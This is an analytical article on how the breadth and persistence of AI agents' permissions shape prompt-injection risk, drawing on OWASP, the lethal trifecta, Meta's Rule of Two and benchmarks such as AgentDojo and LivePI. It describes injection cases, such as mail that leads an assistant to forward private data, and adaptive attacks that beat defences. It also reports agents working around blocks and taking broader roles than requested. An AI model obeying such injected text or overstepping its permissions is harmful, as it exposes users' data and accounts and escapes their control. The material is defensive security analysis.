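# How the breadth and persistence of AI agents' permissions affect attacks on them

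## What an agent's permissions are and how attackers use them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on their results. When a chatbot goes wrong, it produces bad text, but an agent may also send a message, delete a file or pay an invoice. What it can do depends on its permissions: the tools it may call, the credentials it holds and the approvals its users have given it. Attackers want those permissions because an agent with access to a company's mail or code can give them that access too.

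Permissions differ in how much they cover and how long they last. A broad, lasting permission lets an attacker do more damage once an attack succeeds. It may also make the attack more likely to succeed, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### An assistant that answers email

An email assistant might read a person's incoming mail, summarise it and answer some of it. Its language model does the reading and writing, but can only produce text. To act, the model outputs a call to a tool, which is a named function such as one that searches the inbox or sends a message. The software around the model, called the harness, runs these calls, stores approvals and controls which actions may proceed.

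Many harnesses get their tools from MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside systems. *Understanding MCP servers*, the protocol's introduction for developers, gives the example of a tool for sending email that takes a recipient, a subject line and a body. The harness fetches a list of tools from the server, shows it to the model and passes the model's calls back. The model picks a tool based on its reading of the request and the context, so the user need not name the tool or know that it exists. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host, the application in which the model runs, responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorisation decisions, so the host does the harness's job.

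The mail provider requires a credential as proof that the account owner has authorized a request. A mail assistant usually gets this credential through an OAuth grant, in which a user consents to let one service act on their account at another. The user approves access once on a consent page, without sharing a password. The provider then issues a token, a string of characters that the assistant's software sends with every request.

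### Where the permissions sit

The assistant's permissions sit in three places, and different people usually control them.

An agent's permissions depend partly on its list of tools. If the harness offers the model only a tool for reading mail, the model cannot send any. In practice, tools come in packages that hold more than a task needs. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, gives two examples in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. In one, a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks an outside extension that can also modify and delete them. In the other, a team tries a plugin during development and then drops it, but the agent can still call it. Open-ended tools are the extreme case. A tool that runs any command on a computer can do whatever the computer's user account can do.

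A credential's scopes limit what it can be used for. Each scope is a permission that the provider defines and that a token's holder can be given. Google's scopes for Gmail include one that lets an add-on view messages only while it is running, one for sending mail, one for viewing messages and settings, and one for reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all mail in the account. Google tells developers to request the last only if their application must delete mail immediately, bypassing the trash.

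Permissions can also come from stored approvals. When the model asks to send a reply, the harness may show the user a dialog with a button marked "always allow". If the user presses it, the harness stores a grant, which is a record of the approval that lets later matching actions proceed without another question. Products differ in what counts as matching, so users who press the same button in two products may be agreeing to very different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, worked out the approval rules of eight coding agents from their implementations. OpenCode stores the exact command that the user approved. Codex stores the opening part of the command, Gemini CLI only its root, and Goose the name of the tool. Applied to email, the narrowest of these rules would cover only "send this reply to Anna", while the broadest would cover any use of the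 send tool.

The assistant can take an action only if all these layers allow it. It must have a tool that can perform the action, the token's scopes must cover the action, and the harness must find a matching grant, get the user's approval, or have no rule requiring approval. For example, an assistant whose token allows deletion still cannot delete mail if none of its tools can do so.

### Breadth and persistence

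The breadth, or scope, of an agent's permissions is the set of actions and resources they cover. Persistence is how long a permission stays in force after the task for which the user granted it. Either can vary without the other, as the email assistant shows.

| | In force for one task | In force between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | The assistant can view messages while the user runs the add-on, and loses access when the add-on closes. | The assistant can read mail but not send or delete it, and keeps that access so that it can write a summary every morning. |
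| **Broad** | The assistant gets full control of the mailbox for an afternoon's clean-up, and the user revokes its token that evening. | The assistant has full control of the mailbox from the day of set-up onwards, with "always allow" switched on for sending. |

The right-hand column holds standing permissions, which stay in force between tasks whether or not anything needs them. The left-hand column holds just-in-time permissions, which someone grants for one task and withdraws when it ends. Some agents need standing permissions, so granting them isn't always careless. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that runs on a schedule has no user present to approve anything, so it must rely on earlier approvals. The morning summary is one such scheduled task.

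An agent is over-privileged if it holds permissions that its task does not require, which violates the security principle of least privilege. Whether the permissions in any cell of the table are excessive therefore depends on the task. An assistant that writes a daily summary needs to read the whole mailbox, but one that only watches for messages from one airline does not. Deletion rights are reasonable during the clean-up, but if the user forgets to revoke the token, the assistant is over-privileged the next morning even though its permissions have not changed. Zhang and colleagues observe that a grant can be minimal when the user gives it and excessive later. They use the term "residual authority" for grants that remain in force after the context that justified them has ended.

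Persistent permissions tend to become broad ones, partly because of how OAuth normally works. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommend that a client start with a small set of scopes and ask for more when an operation needs them. Each new request should include the old scopes as well, so that the client does not lose permissions it already had. An assistant that needs to read in January, send in March and delete in June can therefore be able to do all three by the end of the year. If a server does not specify which scopes it wants, the protocol directs the client to request every scope the server lists as supported at once, on the reasoning that a general-purpose client cannot tell which ones matter and the user can decide on the consent page. This relies heavily on the consent page, and the same guidance warns that users decline dialogs that list too many scopes.

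### Excessive agency

OWASP calls giving an agent too much power "excessive agency" and traces the problem to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. In its example, a developer wants an assistant to summarize incoming email and picks a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker then sends an email with instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers one remedy for each cause: a plugin that can only read mail (functionality), an OAuth token with a read-only scope (permissions), and a rule that the user reviews every draft and presses "send" (autonomy). It adds that limiting the rate of outgoing mail would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

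In the table above, excessive functionality moves an assistant from the narrow row to the broad one through its tools, and excessive permissions do so through its token. Excessive autonomy belongs mainly in the right-hand column. Confirming each message grants permission for a single action, whereas "always allow" grants standing permission, and a harness that never asks has the same effect as a user approving everything on the first day. The fit is imperfect because a harness can also skip the question during a single task. OWASP does not list duration as a separate cause. A token that a user issued for one afternoon and then forgot has to go under "permissions", where OWASP's examples all concern what a credential can reach, not how long it lasts.

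OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets a model's faulty or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Under this definition, excessive agency determines what damage a malfunction can do. The definition does not address whether an over-privileged agent is also easier to manipulate.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten, with the same three causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection stayed first because of practitioners' votes, although it would have fallen out of the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says that few clean cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop injection. That may well be right, but the numbers would look the same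 if practitioners overrated the threat.

### Steering the agent or stealing its credential

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places so that the model follows it as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the agent, as a stranger might with a shop's customer-service bot. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads while working for somebody else. A private mail assistant is at little risk of direct injection because only its owner talks to it, but anyone who knows the owner's address can attempt indirect injection by sending an email.

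Agents are vulnerable because the owner's request and the body of a stranger's message both reach the model as text, and the model is supposed to adapt to what it reads. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, argue that agents cannot reliably tell operational information from malicious instructions. All three work for companies that sell security or MCP products, though few researchers would dispute the point. They give the example of a support ticket, written in the tone of a customer seeking help, that asks the agent to collect internal logs the customer cannot access and upload them to an outside address. The attack is possible because the agent has access to those logs.

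In the first route of exploitation, the attacker steers the agent that holds a permission but does not steal or change the permission itself. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. For the attack to work, the model has to follow the attacker's instructions, and every layer of permissions has to allow the action. A missing tool, a read-only scope or a confirmation dialog that the user declines can each stop it.

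The other route is to steal the credential. Model Context Protocol's guidance describes an attacker who obtains a token from a leaked log, from a computer's memory or by intercepting it on the user's machine. The attacker can then usually send requests straight to the mail provider without involving the model or the harness. The model's resistance to injection therefore doesn't help, and neither does removing the send tool or having the harness ask before every message. Of the three places where permissions sit, only the credential still limits the attacker, through the token's scopes and the time until it expires or someone revokes it. Revoking a broad token is disruptive because every workflow that depends on it stops at once.

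Sometimes an attacker does not need to steal credentials because the server does not require any. Errico and colleagues cite a search by the security company Knostic that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication enabled, and they note that the protocol did not support OAuth until March 2025. Attackers can also combine steering an agent with stealing credentials. An injected instruction may lead an agent to reveal a token, which the attacker then uses without the agent. Someone who publishes a malicious MCP server can try both from the start, by returning text that steers the agent and by collecting credentials from the machine that runs the server.

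A remedy that protects an agent against steering may not protect it against token theft. OWASP advises giving the mail assistant a plugin that can only read mail, which keeps an attacker from steering the assistant into sending messages. But if the plugin's token still carries the scope for sending, someone who steals the token can send mail.

### Damage without an attacker

Agents also do harm when nobody is attacking them. The mail assistant, asked to clear out old newsletters, might delete a signed contract that came through a mailing list. Errico and colleagues call such an agent an "inadvertent adversary". It makes well-formed tool calls and stays within the available policies, but it exposes a password while fixing a fault, uses a more powerful tool than it needs, or works around a block on an operation. Broad permissions make all of this worse. But because these accidents involve no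 attacker, they are not evidence of how easily one could exploit the agent.

Public discussion often fails to distinguish agents' own errors from attacks on them. OWASP lists both model errors and prompt injection as common triggers of excessive agency, which is sensible for developers who want to prevent both but makes the incident record harder to interpret. In a statement that OWASP (2026) published in September, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, which supports the project, said that excessive agency is the risk on which expert judgement and the incident data agree most clearly. However, a record kept under OWASP's definition can include contracts that an agent deleted by mistake as well as assistants that attackers hijacked. Such a record can show that over-privileged agents cause trouble, but not how much of it comes from attackers unless someone separates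 the two kinds of case.

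## Why broad and lasting permissions should raise the risk

Computer scientists argued for narrow, short-lived permissions decades before anyone built an AI agent, when many users shared one machine and a program run by one user could damage another's files. Most of their argument applies to agents too, and it does not depend on the incident record, which is unclear.

### Three arguments older than agents

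Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, stated the principle of least privilege: every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes improper uses of privilege less likely. This second reason is a claim about prevention, but it concerns programs that interact in ways nobody intended and does not imply that a program with fewer privileges is harder to fool.

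The same paper covers persistence under the heading of "complete mediation", the principle that a system should check every access for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by storing the result of an earlier check. If someone's authority changes, the system has to update every stored result. An "always allow" button creates this kind of stored result. The harness keeps applying the user's approval after the reasons for it have lapsed, unless somebody revokes it.

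*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into programs a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

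Hardy asked what had made the compiler's code wrong, since it was correct when the programmers wrote it. He answered that it became wrong when the staff added the licence. The compiler handled file names the same way before and after, but the extra permission made a harmless request destructive, because without it the operating system would have refused the user's request.

He traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to express which one it was using. He proposed that each request carry its own authority, so that the user's file name would come with only the user's rights. This is harder to arrange for an agent. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code served the user and which served the company, but a language model cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. OpenAI's *Agent security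 in the enterprise* (2026) makes the similar point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, so security teams must verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

The third argument concerns time. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996), Bishop and Dilger studied programs that check a fact and then act as if it were still true. An attacker can exploit such a program only if there is a gap between the check and the action, and the attacker can change the fact during that gap. In one of their examples, a Unix program confirmed that a mailbox was an ordinary file and then wrote to it with full system rights. An attacker who replaced the file between those steps could redirect the write.

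In the mail program, the attacker had to win a race between the check and the action. A stored grant can leave weeks or months between the two, so the attacker hardly needs to hurry. Suppose a user approves a command that runs a project's test script, and the harness stores that exact command. Anyone who can edit the script later can change what the command does, and the old approval will still match. But if only the user can edit the script, the long interval doesn't help an outsider. The risk of a narrow, lasting approval therefore depends on what other people can change after the user grants it.

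### The argument and its premises

Put together and applied to agents, the argument has three premises:

1. Attackers can sometimes steer an agent.
2. A steered agent can do whatever its permissions admit.
3. Permissions that the task does not need add potential harm and no usefulness.

If all three are true, removing unneeded permissions lowers the expected harm and has no downside. The third premise also covers persistence, because a permission that stays in force while no task is using it is unneeded during that time.

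The first premise was widely accepted in 2025, but newer models have made it less obvious. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%.

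These numbers are impressive, and they are the best evidence against the first premise. However, Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested, so they were not adapted to the systems they faced. Adapting an attack can make it much more effective. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", summarises work in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero success rates. Less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time. That figure comes from one researcher, but even a single working attack shows that zero successes in 720 attempts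 did not mean zero risk.

The first premise still holds because it requires only that attacks "sometimes" succeed, and an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of assistants can profit from a very low success rate. A low rate also matters less when credentials are stolen, since a thief with a token doesn't need to steer the agent. However, the risk described in the premise may now be much smaller for some models than for others. In the same evaluation, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded 19.03% of the time.

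Anthropic's own data suggest that permission prompts are weak protection against a steered agent. This matters because an objector to the second premise can say that some safeguard, such as a person who can decline a prompt, usually stands between the agent and the harm. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than in their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifier performs better than people. Still, it is hard to read these figures as support for relying on permission prompts.

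The classifier did much better, blocking 89% of the same commands. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The second premise should therefore say that a steered agent can do whatever its permissions allow and its reviewers miss.

However, a standing approval can let commands skip the reviewer. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Most of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically any code to run. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because they would let commands skip the classifier, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. In auto mode, narrower rules still take effect before the classifier does.

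The third premise is the weakest, because nobody knows everything a task will need when it begins. Hardy's story supports this objection as well as least privilege. Whenever the Tymshare staff tightened the rules for opening files, they broke legitimate programs, and the rules eventually needed fourteen logical operators. An agent's needs are even harder to predict, because the model selects its steps as it works. The same reasoning underlies the Model Context Protocol's advice to request every listed scope when a server names none.

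One answer is to grant permissions when an agent needs them. This works, but it produces more prompts, and people read prompts less carefully as they see more of them. A permission that nobody expects to use therefore has some value, because expectations are sometimes wrong. Anyone deciding whether to cut permissions has to weigh the harm avoided against the tasks that would fail or stall.

Many excessive permissions are still easy to recognise. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. It was clear from the request alone that this was too much. Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings rather than absolute rules, and treated a violation as a reason to review the design carefully.

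### Rules about combinations

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination, but least privilege treats them one at a time. Neither a tool that reads private files nor a tool that posts to the web can leak those files by itself. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies the combination that leads to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can place instructions in something it reads and have it send the data out. Willison argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by never combining all three.

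Willison usually recommends removing external communication, because that reduces usefulness the least. In June 2026 he praised Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests, for doing this with fixed mechanisms that injected text cannot override. OpenAI states that the setting does not keep injections out of the content ChatGPT processes. A malicious page can still distort an answer, but it has much less opportunity to send data out.

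Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta describes three ways an email assistant could comply. It could process mail only from trusted senders (B and C), work without sensitive data (A and C), or read everything but send a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft (A and B). An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then switch irreversibly to a configuration that has access to internal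 systems but cannot communicate.

The trifecta does not account for harm other than data theft. An agent with no private data and no way to send any could still delete a database on a stranger's instructions. Willison acknowledged this gap and welcomed the addition of "change state" in Meta's Rule of Two. However, Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as safe, and Willison objected that this pair can do harm even without access to anything sensitive. Meta does not claim that following the rule is enough and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

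Both rules are too strict for some useful agents. An assistant that answers strangers' email from the owner's records needs all three parts of the trifecta, so avoiding the combination means going without the assistant. The Rule of Two permits it with human supervision, but Meta concedes that supervision is poorly suited to background processes, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

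Neither rule limits how long a permission lasts. The Rule of Two counts properties within a session, which starts with a fresh context window (the text the model can process). But an agent can save hostile text in a note during one session and read it the next day with different permissions. A user who answers the first supervision prompt with "always allow" has also formally supervised the agent, but has removed supervision from everything that follows.

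### A simple exposure model

A simple calculation shows how much the duration of a permission might matter. Suppose that hostile content reaches an agent at random times, twice a year on average, and that the agent reads it on arrival. Suppose also that a permission is in force for a fraction *f* of the year, and that the attacker doesn't know when. The expected number of times that hostile content arrives while the permission is in force is then 2*f* per year, and the probability that this happens at least once in the year is 1 − e^(−2*f*).

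A permission that is always in force has *f* = 1, which gives 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. One that is in force 5% of the time gives 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. The rate of two attacks a year is invented, but limiting the time a permission is in force lowers the risk whatever the rate, and by a larger proportion when attacks are rare.

An agent that encounters hostile content does not always obey it. If each encounter has a 1% chance of leading to a successful attack, the yearly risk is about 2% for the standing permission and 0.1% for the short-lived one. Making the model more resistant lowers both risks but leaves the ratio at about twenty to one.

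Hostile content often arrives through the task itself, contrary to what this argument assumes. In Meta's email example, the assistant receives access to the inbox in order to process the mail, and the hostile message is in the mail. Granting access only while the assistant processes the mail therefore doesn't protect it from that message. A message that arrives while the assistant has no access will also still be there when the next session starts.

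To allow for this, the model can include a share *q* of hostile content that always arrives during a task for which the permission is in force, while the rest arrives at random. The probability of at least one meeting then becomes 1 − e^(−2(*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*)).

| Share of hostile content arriving inside the task | Permission always in force | Permission in force 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 10% |
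| One tenth | 86% | 25% |
| Half | 86% | 65% |
| All | 86% | 86% |

The benefit of a short-lived permission shrinks quickly when hostile content arrives inside the task that needs it. If even a tenth of hostile content arrives that way, the probability that the agent reads some while holding the permission is 25%, up from the original estimate of 10%. Just-in-time permissions should therefore help most when the dangerous permission is unrelated to the content the agent usually reads. For example, an assistant that summarises mail every morning but can delete it only during an occasional clean-up will read most hostile messages when it cannot delete anything, although it may find an old one during the clean-up.

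Short token lifetimes help more against credential theft, because early expiry limits the damage even when an attacker steals the token mid-task.

### What the argument predicts

An injection succeeds only if the model tries the harmful action and the permission system allows it. The older arguments, such as Hardy's compiler example, are almost entirely about what the system allows.

This suggests testing breadth by giving the same model the same hostile text, first with narrow permissions and then with broad ones. The agent should cause more harm with broad permissions, even if the attempt rate, which is the share of attack cases in which the model tries the harmful action, stays the same. When permissions persist, leftover approvals should raise the admission rate, which is the share of attempted harmful actions that the system lets through without asking the user, even if the attempt rate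 doesn't change.

Broad permissions could also make an agent easier to steer, though this would be a separate finding that does not follow from the argument from least privilege. An agent that may read more sources takes in more text written by strangers, which gives attackers more chances to steer it. The harness also shows the model a list of its tools, so adding tools changes what the model reads. And an attacker with more possible goals can choose the one that the model resists least.

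In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with automatic review. The reviewer may have blocked actions that the model attempted just as often, or the model may have attempted fewer of them. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter has to record what the model attempted separately from what the permission system allowed.

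## How attack success is measured

Researchers measure how easily an attacker could exploit an agent by attacking it themselves in a test environment. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches their goal. ASRs from different tests are hard to compare because testers count different things, put different amounts of effort into their attacks and give their agents different permissions. Any of these differences can change the same model's ASR from near zero to near 100%.

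### Building a test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment for prompt injection that researchers still use. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, and gives the agent between 11 and 28 tools in each.

A test case has a user task, such as counting the appointments on a given day in the user's calendar. It also has an injection task, which is the attacker's goal, such as emailing the user's Facebook security code to an outside address. The testers put an instruction to carry out the injection task into data the agent will read during the user task, in a place where an outsider could plausibly have written it. When the agent finishes working, one program checks whether it completed the user task, and another inspects the simulated accounts to see whether it carried out the injection task.

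AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task (an attacker's goal) in the same environment. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases, and the four environments together have 629. Because these cases reuse only 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, they carry less information than 629 unrelated attacks would.

The benchmark is still used to test newer models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports results for 13 models from six providers in all four environments. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current set at more than 900 combinations and describes a control in which testers also give the agent each injection task openly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent fails even then, its apparent resistance to the injected version may just be an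 inability to do the task.

### The denominator

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested attacks using real accounts instead of a simulation. The researchers installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, on a rented server and connected it to a working Gmail account, WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. They controlled the accounts, so a hijacked agent could send an actual email without harming a stranger.

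LivePI has 169 attack cases, which inject instructions through seven channels. The attacks have five goals, including forwarding a summary of private mail, switching off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. Zhao and colleagues ran the cases on five models and found attack success rates from 10.7% to 29.6%. These totals depend on the mix of channels, as the results for three of the models show.

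| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 34% | 30% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Tutorials posted online | 50 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| **All cases** | **169** | **10.7%** | **27.2%** | **29.6%** |

Opus 4.6's attack success rate of 10.7% represents 18 successful attacks, 15 of them through group chats. Without the group chats, the rate would be 1.9%. If each row of the table counted equally, regardless of its number of cases, the overall rate would be 30.4%. All three figures are correct, but for someone who only wants an email assistant, the relevant figure is the 2% for email.

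The group-chat result is also weak evidence about the models. Zhao and colleagues traced it at least partly to the harness, which passed on messages from group members under the same label as the user's own requests. A model that follows its user's requests will therefore follow those from other group members. Email and web text reached the model under a different label, and fewer attacks through those channels worked.

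The 100% success rate in the repository row is based on four cases. An attack that works half the time would succeed all four times in about 6% of such tests, so the result is a reason for concern but a poor estimate of the true success rate.

### The number of tries

Because an attacker whose email fails can send another, many testers report the probability that at least one of several tries succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an older example from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Strong attacks got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

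If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, and much lower at a hundred tries, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others however often they are repeated. Testers therefore have to measure the rate for a hundred tries, because they can't calculate it from the rate for one.

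Varying the wording of an attack helps attackers, as repeating it does. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings of the same injected instruction and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. This raised the success rate by 10% over the best single wording. When the injected text addressed the user or the model by the wrong name, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from about 46% to about 23%.

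### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence will look for one that isn't on the list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study Willison summarised, measured the difference this makes for twelve defences. Its automated attacks generated many candidate texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best ones to produce the next round. Three of the defences show this difference on AgentDojo.

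| Defence | ASR with fixed attacks | ASR with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Filters that scan text for injections did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

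Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken if any one participant broke it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) have since used a large public competition to study indirect injection specifically. Their group included researchers from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

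These attackers arguably had unrealistic help. In the tests of filters, for instance, the search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, whereas a stranger who emails someone's assistant usually learns nothing from a failure. Nasr and colleagues would answer that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. That is a fair aim, but it means an adaptive ASR measures how often a determined, well-equipped attacker succeeds, while a fixed-list ASR measures how often someone succeeds by copying old attacks from the internet. Most real attackers probably fall between the two.

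All twelve defences try to make the model ignore injected text or to catch the text before it does damage. None of them limits what the agent is permitted to do, so their failure is not evidence that removing permissions would fail in the same way.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

AgentDojo uses ordinary programs to determine whether an attack succeeded, because a language model used as a judge would have to read the injected text and might be misled by it. Nasr and colleagues likewise warn that automated raters can be fooled, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

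Some attack goals, such as summarising an inbox, are hard to check with a program because an agent can achieve them in many ways. LivePI used GPT-5.3 as a judge, and the researchers also inspected outgoing mail, transaction records and security settings, where an attack should have left traces. They acknowledge that the judge may be biased, especially as it belongs to the same family as one of the tested models. They counted an attack as successful only if its goal was achieved and the injected text had influenced the agent. This excludes the agent's own mistakes from the ASR, whereas the incident records behind OWASP's ranking do not reliably exclude them.

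Programs that check whether an attack succeeded can be too strict. One of the attacker's goals in AgentDojo's travel tasks is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did only one of the two, and the recorded attack success rate (ASR) was 0%, even though the hotel booking alone would cost the user money.

### Why usefulness belongs beside it

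An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless testers also report how well the agent does its ordinary work, because an agent that refuses every request or is unable to finish any task has an ASR of zero.

AgentDojo measures an agent's usefulness in two ways. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Most models in the original tests lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility when attacked. That loss matters in itself because some attackers only want to stop the agent from working. One defence in the tests, a detector that aborted the agent when it flagged suspicious text, raised so many false alarms that usefulness fell sharply.

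Kill-chain tests, which follow an attack through its stages, show that an agent can be both secure and useful. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that two Claude models resisted all 164 attacks and still completed all of their legitimate tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 90% of its tasks, but 53% of the attacks on it succeeded, so a user who looked only at the finished work would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

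### Splitting the rate into three factors

Splitting the ASR separates the model's part in an attack from the permission system's. For an attack that goes through without a question to the user, the probability of success is a product of three factors:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(admitted without asking | attempt) × P(success | admitted)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor counts only the cases that passed the previous step. P(attempt), the attempt rate, depends on the model, the attacker's wording and everything else the model reads, including its list of tools. P(admitted without asking | attempt) is the admission rate, which stored approvals raise. P(success | admitted) is the share of admitted actions that achieve the attacker's goal. An admitted request to delete mail can still fail if the token lacks the scope for deletion or the model picks the wrong message.

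Two imaginary mail assistants show why the split matters. Their numbers are invented, and both have an ASR of 2%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 40% | 4% |
| Admission rate | 10% | 100% |
| Success once admitted | 50% | 50% |
| **ASR** | **2%** | **2%** |
| ASR if standing approvals raise the admission rate to 100% | 20% | 2% |
| ASR if a better attack raises the attempt rate to 80% | 4% | 40% |

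Two agents with the same attack success rate (ASR) can face different risks, which a buyer comparing only their ASRs would not see. Agent A's model is easily fooled, but its harness is strict. Its owner can multiply the risk by ten by pressing "always allow" too often. Agent B's harness already allows every action, so further approvals change nothing. Its safety depends entirely on its model, so it becomes highly vulnerable once someone finds a better attack.

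The product leaves out attacks that succeed because the user approves a permission prompt. This separates the effect of existing permissions from the effect of inattentive people, but it understates the total risk where people approve prompts out of habit. In LivePI, for example, Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that combined a filter for suspicious text with rules that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the ASR fell from 27.2% to 0%, but they counted an action as stopped once it went to review. If the reviewers approved actions as readily as Anthropic's paid testers did, many of the reviewed attacks would succeed.

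The same defence interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary tasks. Zhao and colleagues caution that these tasks seldom touched the resources their custom rules protected, so an agent doing more sensitive work could be interrupted more often.

Wang and Zhang's experiment shows how recording intermediate steps can reveal where an attack stops. They put a unique code into each injected text and logged how far the code travelled in each run. The 950 runs included clean ones for comparison. Every attacked agent read its injection, so the models differed only in what happened afterwards. In one set-up, an agent summarised a poisoned web page and a second agent worked from the summary. In 40 runs where a Claude model wrote the summary, the code never appeared in it. An ordinary ASR would have counted the second agent as resisting an attack that never reached it. However, the method would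 miss a malicious instruction that stayed in the summary after the code was dropped.

The channel that delivered the injection mattered at least as much as in LivePI. DeepSeek's chat model followed none of the 24 injections that Wang and Zhang planted in its stored memory, but all 8 that arrived in a tool's output. These stages track the injected text, but they do not separate what the model attempted from what the permission system allowed. Only experiments that log both, as some work on stored approvals does, can measure the factors in the equation.

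### GrantBox and fixed permissions

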